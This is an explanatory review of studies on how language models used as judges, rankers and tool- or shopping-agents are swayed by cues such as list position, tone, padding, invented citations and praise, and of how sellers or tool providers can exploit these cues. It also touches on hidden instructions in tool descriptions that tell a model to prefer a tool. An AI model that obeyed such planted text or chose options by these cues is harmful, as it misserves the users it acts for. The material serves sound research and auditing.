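# How the biases of language models as evaluators can be used to win their choices

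## What does it mean to win a language model's choice?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Most people know these models for producing text, but companies and researchers also use them to choose the better of two answers, the web pages to rank highest, or the product to buy. Someone gains from each of these choices, and the choice can depend on features unrelated to merit, such as an option's place in the list or a line of praise in its description. A seller or author who knows which features influence a model can sometimes win its choice without offering anything better.

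### Three settings

A judge is a language model that compares two or more answers and says which is better. In a typical case from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), two chatbots had to explain, with three examples, how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One repeated the same phrase about the money supply, while the other wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, read both and picked the second. Developers like using models as judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Developers use the verdicts to score models and also as rewards when they train new ones (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Justice or Prejudice?*).

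Ranking is the same task with a longer list. For example, someone asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a carpet. The assistant fetches ten web pages, a model ranks them, and the assistant writes its reply from the first few. The owner of the page ranked seventh would like it to be among those few. Sellers and publishers already edit their text to rank higher, a practice commonly called generative engine optimisation (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *GEO-Bench*).

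An agent is a language model that acts for a user, and the choices discussed here usually have one winner. Suppose a user wants to email 120 people, and one tool can email at most 3 recipients while another can email at most 500. The agent reads both listings and calls one. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) used this pair among others. Agents often find such tools in a registry, a public directory in which providers describe their own tools. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the common protocols, the model sees only a tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts. Shopping works in much the same way. In the mock online shop built for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), the agent sees eight products on one page and puts one in the cart.

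### When a choice is biased

An option can be an answer, document, tool or product, and its fit is how well it does what the user asked for. Only the email tool with room for 500 recipients fits the request. A cue is a feature of an option, or of its presentation, that should not affect the choice. A model has a bias when a cue changes its choice even though every option's fit stays the same. Price and buyers' ratings are not cues, because a careful human shopper would weigh them too.

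Holding fit constant is the hard part of the experiments. Faghih and colleagues did this most directly. They offered the model two copies of one tool, with the same function and inputs, after editing the description of one copy. Any preference between them must then come from the wording or the order. Allouah and colleagues randomly shuffled the eight products over hundreds of trials, so that on average no position on the page held better products than another. Ye and colleagues told a language model to rewrite one of two answers, for example in an angry tone, while keeping the content. This method is the weakest of the three because a rewrite can make unintended changes, such as making an explanation of a sum less clear as well as angrier.

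Work on these biases in judges of chatbots took shape in 2023. That May, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that judges often reversed their verdict when two answers swapped places. A month later, Zheng and colleagues named three biases. Position bias is a preference for an option because of where it stands. To test for it, they had one model answer each question twice, then had judges compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer text that is no better in content. To test for it, they took 23 answers containing a list and put a paraphrase of the list in front of it. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each chose the padded version over the original 21 times out of 23, while GPT-4 did so only twice. Self-enhancement bias, which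 later authors mostly call self-preference, is a judge's preference for its own text beyond what the text's quality explains. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether this bias existed.

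Later catalogues included more biases. Ye and colleagues listed twelve, including emotional tone, authority (an invented citation makes an answer more convincing) and majority opinion (a claim that 90% of people prefer the answer has the same effect). The early figures describe old models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that the judges of 2026 hardly react to the order of answers any more, though tone and citations still affect their choices.

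### From bias to lever

A bias makes a model's choices less accurate whether or not anyone exploits it. Someone with an interest in the outcome can use it to win the choice when they control the cue that triggers it, can predict whether that cue will help or hurt an option, and don't have to improve the option for the cue to work.

In an early case from 2023, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge its own answers to 80 questions against those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% (66 of 80) when it came second, even though the prompt told the judge to ignore the order. Anyone running this test could have made Vicuna look strong by putting its answers second. Vicuna's developers could not have done this if they had sent their answers to somebody else's test, because the person who writes the judge's prompt sets the order.

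A bias may also fail to help a party because its direction is unknown or unfavourable. In the same experiments, GPT-4 leaned towards the first answer and ChatGPT towards the second, so a party that did not know which model would judge could not know which position would help it. An invented citation may lend an answer authority or arouse suspicion, and padding may look thorough or long-winded, so Lukassen and colleagues tested both cues on the better answer as well as the worse one. A judge that marks an answer down for a citation is still biased, but an author cannot use that bias by adding one.

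The paraphrased list is a clear case of winning without improving, since the padded answer contains nothing new. By contrast, a weather service that adds the true resolution of its forecast grid to its description helps the agent judge whether the service fits the task, and the model should take that fact into account. Usage examples fall in between. The Model Context Protocol, a widespread standard for connecting models with tools, recommends including them in tool descriptions. They may help a model call the tool correctly, so a provider whose tool wins more often after adding one has not necessarily exploited a bias.

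### Who controls which cue

| Cue | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Place in the list | The platform, or whoever writes the judge's prompt |
| Badges such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" | The platform |
| Praise, tone, length, citations and claims of popularity in the text | The provider or author |
| Which model writes the text | Anyone who publishes text |

In the third row, providers have a lot of freedom in how they present their tools. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a systematic study of tool descriptions for the Model Context Protocol, treats them as free text under deliberately loose constraints and reports that they often misstate or omit important information. Providers also choose the tool's name. They normally cannot edit a rival's listing, so cues that lower an option's chances are of little use to them.

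Platforms decide which tools to admit and what appears beside each entry, including whether to use badges. OpenAI has let outside developers submit apps since December 2025, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), and reviews them before publishing them in its directory. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, promises that its directory of connectors (links between Claude and outside services) gives none of them a preferred status and does not recommend one over another. Such a promise limits how the platform can favor a tool, but a provider can still put much the same message in the tool's description, for example by saying that the tool is popular.

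The method in the fourth row differs from the rest because it takes almost no effort and leaves no visible sign. If a judge or ranker prefers text from a certain model, any author can have that model rewrite a page.

### Marketing, false claims and hidden instructions

Calling a product "world-class" is ordinary marketing and makes no claim that anyone could check. Wang's experiments with tools isolate this kind of language: superlatives, popularity among developers, the approval of unnamed experts and promises of happy users. A script confirmed that none of the phrases contained a number, a unit or a word about what the tool can do.

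Checking can expose false claims, which come in two kinds that need different remedies. An invented endorsement is a cue like any other, because even a true endorsement would not change what the tool does. A false limit, such as 500 recipients when the real number is 3, misrepresents how well the tool fits the task. A model that believes the false number can reason perfectly well and still choose badly, so correcting for bias would not help and somebody has to verify the number. Anthropic's software directory policy requires that descriptions match what the software does and promise no missing features.

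Hidden instructions are commands to the model placed in the text, perhaps encoded or out of a human reader's sight. The attack succeeds if the model obeys, so it doesn't depend on how the model compares the options. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden or encoded instructions or that tell Claude to promote products. The subject of bias covers only marketing and false claims, because they compete for a choice that the model is still making on behalf of the user.

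The border between praise and instruction is not perfectly sharp. Faghih and colleagues tested one edit that openly states that the tool is the most effective one and that models should call it whenever they can. The first half is praise and the second half is an instruction, so a large effect from such a line is not evidence about praise alone. The fair play section of OpenAI's plugin guidelines covers such lines and forbids descriptions that tell the model to prefer one plugin over others.

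### How to measure a bias

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a line of praise moves a judge. She takes 100 pairs of answers and shows each pair in both orders, which makes 200 prompts. She sends every prompt twice without the praise, and once more with the praise added to one of the answers. On the plain repetition, 8 of the 200 verdicts change, or 4%. With the praise, 38 verdicts differ from the first round, or 19%. The excess is the difference between the two shares:

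$$\text{excess} = 19\% - 4\% = 15 \text{ points}$$

Points are percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 60% is 10 points.

The repetition matters because language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo changed 14% of its verdicts when the prompt was repeated unchanged and 18% when the two answers swapped places, an excess of only 4 points. The 18% alone would have suggested a serious position bias. ChatGPT changed 9% on repetition and 43% after the swap, an excess of 34 points.

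Testing both orders matters because a bias towards one position can be mistaken for something else. In the data that Ye and colleagues released, the better answer always comes first. Lukassen and colleagues observed that a judge favouring the first answer would look accurate on such data, so they put the better answer second in half of the pairs. When position is itself the cue under study, the experimenter swaps the answers instead of adding praise.

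Lukassen and colleagues, whose measure this is, show that the excess tends to err on the low side. Chance sometimes flips back a verdict that the cue had just flipped, and the change disappears from the count. If $q$ is the share of verdicts that the cue alone would change, $r$ the share that changes on repetition, and the two act independently, then

$$\text{excess} = q(1 - 2r)$$

In the example $r$ is 0.04, so an excess of 15 points means that the praise itself changed about 16% of the verdicts. For a judge that changes a tenth of its verdicts by chance, the excess is a fifth smaller than the true effect. The excess does not overstate the effect, provided that verdicts change by chance as often on the prompts with the cue as on the repeated ones.

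A full audit needs more than this. The excess counts changes in either direction, so telling a lever from a mere bias also requires the change in how often the model picks an option, which is what studies of agents mostly report. Suppose that 30 of the 38 changed verdicts went to the answer with the praise and 8 went away from it. That answer then won 22 more of the 200 verdicts, so its author gained 11 points. If the 38 changes had split evenly, 19 each way, the excess would still be 15 points, but the author would have gained nothing.

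## How biased are current models when they compare answers?

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues applied this measure to fifteen models. Two were judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Five were language models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The other eight were typed decision models, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text.

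The five 2026 judges have almost none of their predecessors' position bias, and claims of popularity and famous names hardly change their verdicts. But they react to other cues, and they are not less biased overall. Averaged over all tests, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o.

### The twelve tests

Lukassen and colleagues tested nine of the twelve biases that Ye and colleagues catalogued in their benchmark, CALM, and added three tests of their own. They left out the other three CALM biases because those concern the judge's own answers or reasoning, which a typed decision model doesn't write.

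Every test starts from a question with two answers, one of them known to be better. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers for 533 mathematics and science questions. Both reach the right result, but one is harder to follow. For a question about the price of a pen, the better answer explains the sum in plain sentences, while the worse one uses slang and ends with "dude". The other 439 questions come from public collections of answer pairs for training chatbots, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. In one, a user asks an AI assistant how far it is from Paris. The preferred answer explains that an AI has no physical location, while the rejected one only expresses uncertainty about the distance.

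Each judge compared every original pair twice, then compared the same pair with one change. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the changes that depend on an answer's content: padding, an emotional tone, an invented citation, or nonsensical reasoning that still ends in the right result. The other changes came from fixed templates, such as a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer, or a note that one assistant loves pasta. Each judge received 15,195 prompts, and every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

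Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only when the lower end of the 95% interval for its excess is above 5 points. They computed each interval by redrawing the questions at random 10,000 times. Any threshold is a judgment call, but without one almost every effect would count as a bias. Leaving out the test with nonsensical reasoning, the effect is too large to be chance in 81 of the 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, but it passes the threshold in only 43.

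The table gives the excess in points. The brackets show how many models have a bias.

| Cue | Which answer carries it | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | Each in turn | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 (5) | 24 to 39 (8) |
| Invented citation | Better | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 (5) | 8 to 38 (7) |
| Invented citation | Worse | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 (3) | 8 to 18 (7) |
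| Padding | Better | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 (5) | 2 to 14 (3) |
| Padding | Worse | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 (0) | 0 to 10 (1) |
| Swapped places | Both | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 (0) | 8 to 24 (8) |
| Claimed majority | Worse | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 (0) | 3 to 27 (5) |
| Famous model's name | Worse | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 (0) | 2 to 21 (3) |
| Nonsensical reasoning | Better | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 (1) | 1 to 12 (1) |
| Note about food | Each in turn | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 (1) | 1 to 6 (0) |
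| Note about identity | Each in turn | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 (0) | 2 to 9 (1) |
| Neutral note | Each in turn | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 (0) | 2 to 5 (0) |

In the nonsensical reasoning row, unlike the others, the excess measures how often the verdict stays the same. The verdict should change here, because the nonsense makes the better answer the worse one. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed the nonsense in about a third of cases.

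### What changed since 2024

Position bias changed the most. Swapping the answers gave an excess of 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the five judges of 2026, none of which passes the threshold. However, the intervals for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B reach 9 and 10 points, so a modest position bias remains possible in these two. The 2026 judges also show no clear bias from claimed majorities or famous names, though some bias remains possible there too.

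Emotional tone is the strongest cue for these judges, and it has not weakened since 2024. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote 150 pairs in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, one answer at a time. One angry answer to a sum about car prices begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" but is still correct. When the better answer was rewritten, the median 2026 judge changed 44% of its verdicts for cheerful rewrites, about 75% for sad and fearful ones, and 80% for angry ones. Its accuracy, the share of verdicts for the better answer, fell from 97% to 30%. The excess of about 35 points in the table understates this effect because it also includes rewrites of the worse answer, which changed almost no verdicts.

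It is hard to say how much of this is bias. A person might also prefer a calm explanation to a rude one, and nobody collected human verdicts on these rewrites. The rewrites may also have reduced clarity, which is the main difference between the two answers in a pair. That might be why some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed hardly any, so the prompt accounts for about 90% of the variation among the text-writing judges. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that only rewrites with the same clarity could isolate the effect of tone.

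The notes about identity, which describe an assistant as, for example, female, Black or a refugee, changed no more verdicts than a control note that calls the assistant a software engineer. This result is more reassuring, but a single artificial sentence is a narrow test, and Lukassen and colleagues warn against using it to certify a judge as fair.

### Rewarded and punished cues

A judge rewards a cue when it picks the answer with the cue more often, and punishes a cue when it picks that answer less often. Both are biases, and both can make the worse answer win. Rewarding a cue can do this when the cue is in the worse answer, and punishing it can when the cue is in the better one. Punishing a cue in the worse answer only confirms a verdict that was already right.

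A test can miss a bias if it changes only the worse answer. Adding an emotional tone to the worse answer left the median 2026 judge with an accuracy of 99%, slightly above the 97% without it. That result alone would have made the judge look very robust, but its accuracy drops to 30% when the tone is on the better answer. CALM tests tone on both answers but padding only on the worse one, so Lukassen and colleagues added a test with padding on the better answer. All five judges of 2026 look immune to padding in CALM's version but show a bias in the added one.

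The direction of a bias matters more than its size to anyone who wants to win a choice. Every 2026 judge shows a bias in three tests: tone, citations added to the better answer, and padding added to the better answer. The judges penalize these cues in all three tests, so an author does best to write plainly without them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, rewarded both padding and citations, so adding them could help win its choices.

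Judges may be right to penalize invented citations. Some are absurd, such as a quotation about birds leaving the nest that the text attributes to Nelson Mandela. The experiment does not show whether judges would also penalize an answer for citing a real, relevant source.

### Typed decision models as judges

A typed decision model receives a text and a question with fixed options, such as "A is better" and "B is better", and computes a probability for each option in a single pass. Most are language models with additional training for this task. Perplexity Decider, for instance, is Qwen3.8-27B with its text-writing component replaced by one that scores options. Their advantages are price and speed. The median 2026 judge costs 37 times as much per verdict and takes six times as long, mostly because it also writes an explanation.

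Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that the typed decision model Jev comes within three points of GPT-6's accuracy on tasks where a judge can read the verdict from the text. It trails by 7 to 28 points where the judge has to work out the answer, as in mathematics and code.

All eight models in the October tests are biased, each in three to eight of the twelve tests. The five judges of 2026 were biased in three to five. All eight models have a position bias, which none of the five judges clearly shows. Five of the models lean towards the answer in second place and three towards the one in first. A claim that the majority prefers an answer biases five of the eight models, and a famous model's name biases three.

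Solar Decide has the fewest biases, but it is not the most robust model. It changed about one in ten verdicts when it was given the same prompt from the chatbot pairs again. This noise widens the intervals so much that seven of its tests have no clear outcome. On these prompts, six of the other models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, while the 2026 judges repeated between 91% and 98%.

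Turning a language model into a typed decision model can apparently add a bias. In response to a claim that most people preferred one answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance. Perplexity Decider and Clef, both built on it, changed 26 and 27. The cause could be the new training, the missing explanation or the different form of the request, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

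When the order of the answers was swapped, Clef and Qwen3.8-27B changed nearly the same share of verdicts, 13.9% and 14.8%. Clef's excess for position is 14 points and Qwen's only 6, because the excess leaves out changes that happen by chance, and Qwen makes more of those. For a user who relies on a single verdict, a swap is about equally likely to change it with either model.

The two kinds of judge also tend to fail on the same prompts. When a cue changes one judge's verdict, it also changes the verdict of a judge of the other kind in 27% of cases, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stays the same. The overlap between two typed decision models is about as large. Text that sways one judge is therefore more likely to sway another, even one from a different company, so a second judge's verdict is not fully independent of the first's.

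### Close calls

The probabilities that typed decision models return show which verdicts a cue can change. In nine of the eleven tests with a cue that should not matter, close comparisons changed more easily than clear ones. Across those nine tests, cues changed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The odds of a change roughly halved with each additional 0.1 of probability. Lukassen and colleagues describe the same pattern in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, where reversing the order of the answers changed 46% of Jev's verdicts below 0.6 but only 3 of 1,293 at 0.9 or above.

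The exceptions are an emotional tone and a citation on the better answer, which changed even verdicts that a model had given with more than 0.9 confidence. The tone changed about half of these verdicts, and the citation changed 14%.

This fits an earlier finding by Ye and colleagues that judges were less robust on the chatbot pairs than on the mathematics and science questions. They suggested that the chatbot answers are closer in quality, so a small bias can change the judge's choice. If so, cues should matter most when the options suit the user about equally well. Each wrong choice may then do little harm, but it still determines which seller gets the customer.

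A cue can also move the probability without changing the verdict. Swapping the answers' places, or adding a claimed majority, an emotional tone or a citation to the worse answer, moved the median typed decision model's probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts without changing its verdict. Repeating the prompt unchanged moved the probability by only 0.003. A developer who only counts winners will miss these shifts, but using the probability as a reward in training passes them on to the new model.

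### Why other studies find larger effects

Several other studies from 2026 report a larger effect of order or length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts. They showed every pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.094 for DeepSeek V3.2, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

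The score looks smaller than an excess, but the two are on different scales. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which a judge picks whichever answer comes first, and $b$ the share in which it picks whichever comes second. Leaving ties aside,

$$\left|P(\text{first place wins}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| = \frac{|a - b|}{2}$$

Swapping the answers changes the verdict in a share $a + b$ of the pairs, which is at least twice the score. Swaps must therefore have changed at least 17% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and at least 25% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. In the October tests, swaps changed 4 to 15% of the 2026 judges' verdicts, without subtracting changes due to chance.

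Part of the difference comes from the models, since Lukassen and colleagues tested newer versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But release date doesn't explain all of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from almost the same time, scored 0.125. Norman and colleagues found the highest scores among small, inexpensive models, which are attractive for judging in bulk. Gemini 2.5 Flash also repeated more than 95% of its verdicts on identical prompts, so a developer who checked only its consistency would have missed the bias.

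Position bias also depends on the task. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared ways of reducing bias in five judges, again including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no position bias in any of them. The shares of verdicts for the first and second answers differed by at most 0.04. However, Soumik showed each judge two identical answers and allowed it to declare a tie, an option that a judge doesn't have when it must choose between two different answers.

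Swapping the order of the answers seems to change more verdicts when the comparisons are harder. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) swapped the answers in JudgeBench, a set of pairs that tests whether a judge can tell which answer is correct. The strongest typed decision models changed 7.7 to 12.9% of their verdicts. The small model Kev 4B changed 38.6%, compared with 19% in the October tests, probably because a small model often cannot work out the correct answer, so many of its decisions are close.

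Length bias depends even more clearly on which answers are compared. Soumik paired answers with versions about 2.8 times as long, in which the added text was mostly filler. The share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In Soumik's pairs, padding only has to break a tie, whereas in CALM the padded answer competes with a clearly better one, so padding has to overturn a real difference in quality. Norman and colleagues found practically no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but their pairs were ordinary answers that differ in much besides length, which makes the correlation an insensitive test of length bias.

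Subramanian measured how much accuracy typed decision models lose when the wrong answer is the more elaborate of the two. Jev lost 12.9 points, about as much as GPT-5.6 without step-by-step reasoning (11.3), and the others lost between 15.0 and 33.1. Unlike CALM's padding, which repeats what is already there, elaboration may make an answer look more thorough.

Formatting had a larger effect than length in four of Soumik's five judges, and CALM does not test for it. He gave the judges the same content once as plain prose and once with markdown, the marks that produce headings, lists and bold type. The preference for markdown ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it in 73 to 97% of the same pairs. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is wide. Any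 author can add headings and lists to an answer.

Judges that also read images often give them too little weight. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 such judges score single answers about pictures from 1 to 10, then replaced each picture with a black image. The scores should have dropped, because nobody can check the answer without the picture, but on average they fell by only 29% of the possible amount. The drop was 91% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19% for GPT-5.1. Removing the question as well brought GPT-5.1's drop to only 20%. Such a judge largely scores how plausible an answer sounds, so a fluent writer can get a high score with a wrong answer.

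In a smaller test of five of these models, Lee and colleagues found that some were swayed much more than others by the order of the answers, and that padding was the greater problem. The design made both effects easier to produce. The order test compared two good answers, so many of the comparisons were probably close. The length test compared each answer with a padded version of itself and counted every choice of the padded version as a failure, so a judge that chose at random would fail half the time.

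These differences make it risky to apply the low figures for 2026 to other choices. The October tests used pairs with a known better answer, although some of the rejected chatbot answers may be as good as the preferred ones. Many real judgments, such as whether an explanation would help a lay reader, have no known better answer, and Lukassen and colleagues expect tone and style to matter more in those cases. They also tested only comparisons of two answers, with little or no hidden reasoning, while a ranker or a shopping agent chooses from a longer list.

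## Does a better place in the list win?

Position in a list often affects which tool or product a language model chooses when it acts as an agent, although the order of two answers now hardly affects the verdicts of models used as judges in 2026. When the options suit the user about equally well, many of the models in recent experiments choose largely by position, and some do so almost every time.

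The most likely explanation is that the judges and the agents faced different choices. Lukassen and colleagues gave their judges pairs in which one answer was better, so a judge had a reason to prefer it wherever it appeared. An agent choosing between two equally good weather services has no such reason but must still call one. The models also differ. Most of the agent experiments used models from 2025 or early 2026, and newer agents may depend less on order.

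### Identical options

In the simplest test, Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two copies of one tool with the same description and inputs. It used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The 13.6% overstates how often GPT-4.1 preferred the second copy, because it sometimes called both. It used at least one copy correctly in 81.0% of cases, so it used both correctly in 12.8% and only the second in 0.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the first copy correctly in 76.7% of cases and the second in none. The names of the two copies end in 1 and 2, which may have contributed to the gap.

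Wang repeated the test in 2026 with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. When the listings were identical, both models picked the first tool about 86% of the time and the second about 14%, a gap of 72 percentage points. In an earlier, exploratory experiment with two neutral listings, GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 picked the first tool in 80 to 97% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly preferred second place, picking the first tool in only 21% of trials.

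Such large gaps could come from even a slight preference in the model, because Wang ran the main experiment at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer. A model that leans towards the first tool by 51 to 49 would pick it every time. For the provider in second place, this is as bad as a strong preference. Thousands of users with the same agent all get the same tie-break, whereas human shoppers with different habits would spread their choices over both tools.

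The gap shrinks when the listings differ in something that matters. For GPT-5.4-nano, it was 72 points with identical listings, 47 with listings that were worded differently but equally good, and 0 when one of the tools did not cover the region or language in the request. For GPT-5.4-mini, the gap with differently worded listings was 78 points, about as large as with identical ones. Wang made these comparisons after seeing the data.

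A model's preferred place can also change with what the listings contain. When Wang added praise to a tool whose numeric limit was too small for the task, nano favoured the second place by 71 points. Nano has the opposite preference when the tools are identical, so a provider who knew only that would have predicted the wrong place.

Experimenters can easily miss a preference for a position in the list. Suppose two products take turns in first position and an agent always picks the first. Each product then wins half the trials, and the agent seems indifferent between them. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, warn that this can mislead any test based on choices, including tests of judges. They left one model, Llama-3.1-8B, out of their comparisons between models because position drove its choices so strongly.

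### Five tools for the same job

Real registries seldom contain exact copies. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore used real services from RapidAPI, a marketplace for software interfaces. They formed ten groups of five services that do the same job, such as translation or weather forecasts. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five services could answer. They sent each request five times, rotating the list so that every service appeared once in each position.

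If order had no influence, each position would receive a fifth of the choices. Blankenstein and colleagues measure the distance from this ideal with the total variation:

$$\delta_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| P_i - \frac{1}{K} \right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of positions and $P_i$ is the share of choices that go to position $i$. The value $\delta_{\text{pos}}$ is the share of choices that would have to move to other positions for all positions to be chosen equally often. If a model picks the first of five tools in 60% of cases and each of the others in 10%, then $\delta_{\text{pos}}$ is 0.4. A model that always picks the same position scores 0.8, the maximum for five tools. The same formula, applied to the services instead of their positions, measures how strongly a model favours particular providers.

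| Model | Bias by position | Bias by provider |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.17 | 0.33 |

All seven models are biased towards certain providers and certain positions in the list, but within a single group of services, one bias usually dominates. A model either keeps choosing the same provider wherever it is listed, or has no clear favourite and chooses by position. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no service stands out.

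Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. A model that always picks the same provider will pick every position equally often as the list rotates, so its position score is 0. Likewise, a model that always picks the first position will pick every provider equally often. A high score on one measure therefore limits the other. But both scores can also be low, as they would be if a model without a favourite chose at random, so the arithmetic doesn't explain why the models mostly followed the order instead. That result agrees with Wang's experiments.

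### A shop with eight products

Products in a shop differ in price, ratings and much else, so an agent can choose by more than their order. Allouah and colleagues measured the effect of order in ACES, their mock online shop, which shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to buy, say, a good office lamp for a typical person.

The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and randomly changing the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges in each. Because these changes didn't depend on how attractive a product was to begin with, a statistical model can separate their effects.

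The model they used is a conditional logit, a standard tool for studying how people choose. It gives each product $j$ a score $U_j$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{agent picks } j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

A product's score is the sum of amounts for its row, column, rating, number of reviews, price and any badge, plus a constant for everything else about the product. A better rating and more reviews raise the score, and a higher price lowers it. The fitting procedure finds the amounts that best explain the agent's choices. Only differences between scores matter, so the amounts for the bottom row and the rightmost column can be set to zero.

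For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to the score. The first three columns add −0.297, 0.557 and 0.416. Now imagine that all eight products are identical. The product at the bottom right has a score of 0, so its weight in the formula is $e^0 = 1$. A product in the top row and second column has a score of $1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781$ and a weight of about 5.94. The weights of all eight places add up to 22.02, which gives

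$$\frac{1}{22.02} \approx 4.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5.94}{22.02} \approx 27\%$$

The same product would sell about six times as often in the better place. The same calculation with the published amounts for the other two models gives the following shares. If position had no effect, each place would get 12.5%.

| Place | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
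| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models pick products in the top row more often than those in other rows, but their column biases differ. GPT-4.1 picks products in the top left corner far more often than those anywhere else, while Claude Sonnet 4 picks a product there slightly less often than chance.

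Real products differ, and the effect of a move depends on how strong a product already is. Moving up to the top row multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 by $e^{1.224} \approx 3.4$, enough to make up for a doubling of its price. If its rivals' scores stay the same, a product with a 50% chance rises to 77%, one with a 1% chance rises to about 3%, and one with a 95% chance rises to 98%. This fits the idea that order matters most in close contests, but it is weak evidence because the formula assumes this pattern.

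### Updates and plain lists

A model update can change which places in the list are preferred. While Allouah and colleagues were working on their study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview slightly preferred the bottom row (−0.071), whereas the official version clearly preferred the top row (0.586). Sales of several products rose or fell substantially, with one fitness watch losing 25 points, although nothing about the products had changed.

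Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row rose from 0.344 in early August 2025 to 0.659 in late September, even though the model's name stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change over the same weeks.

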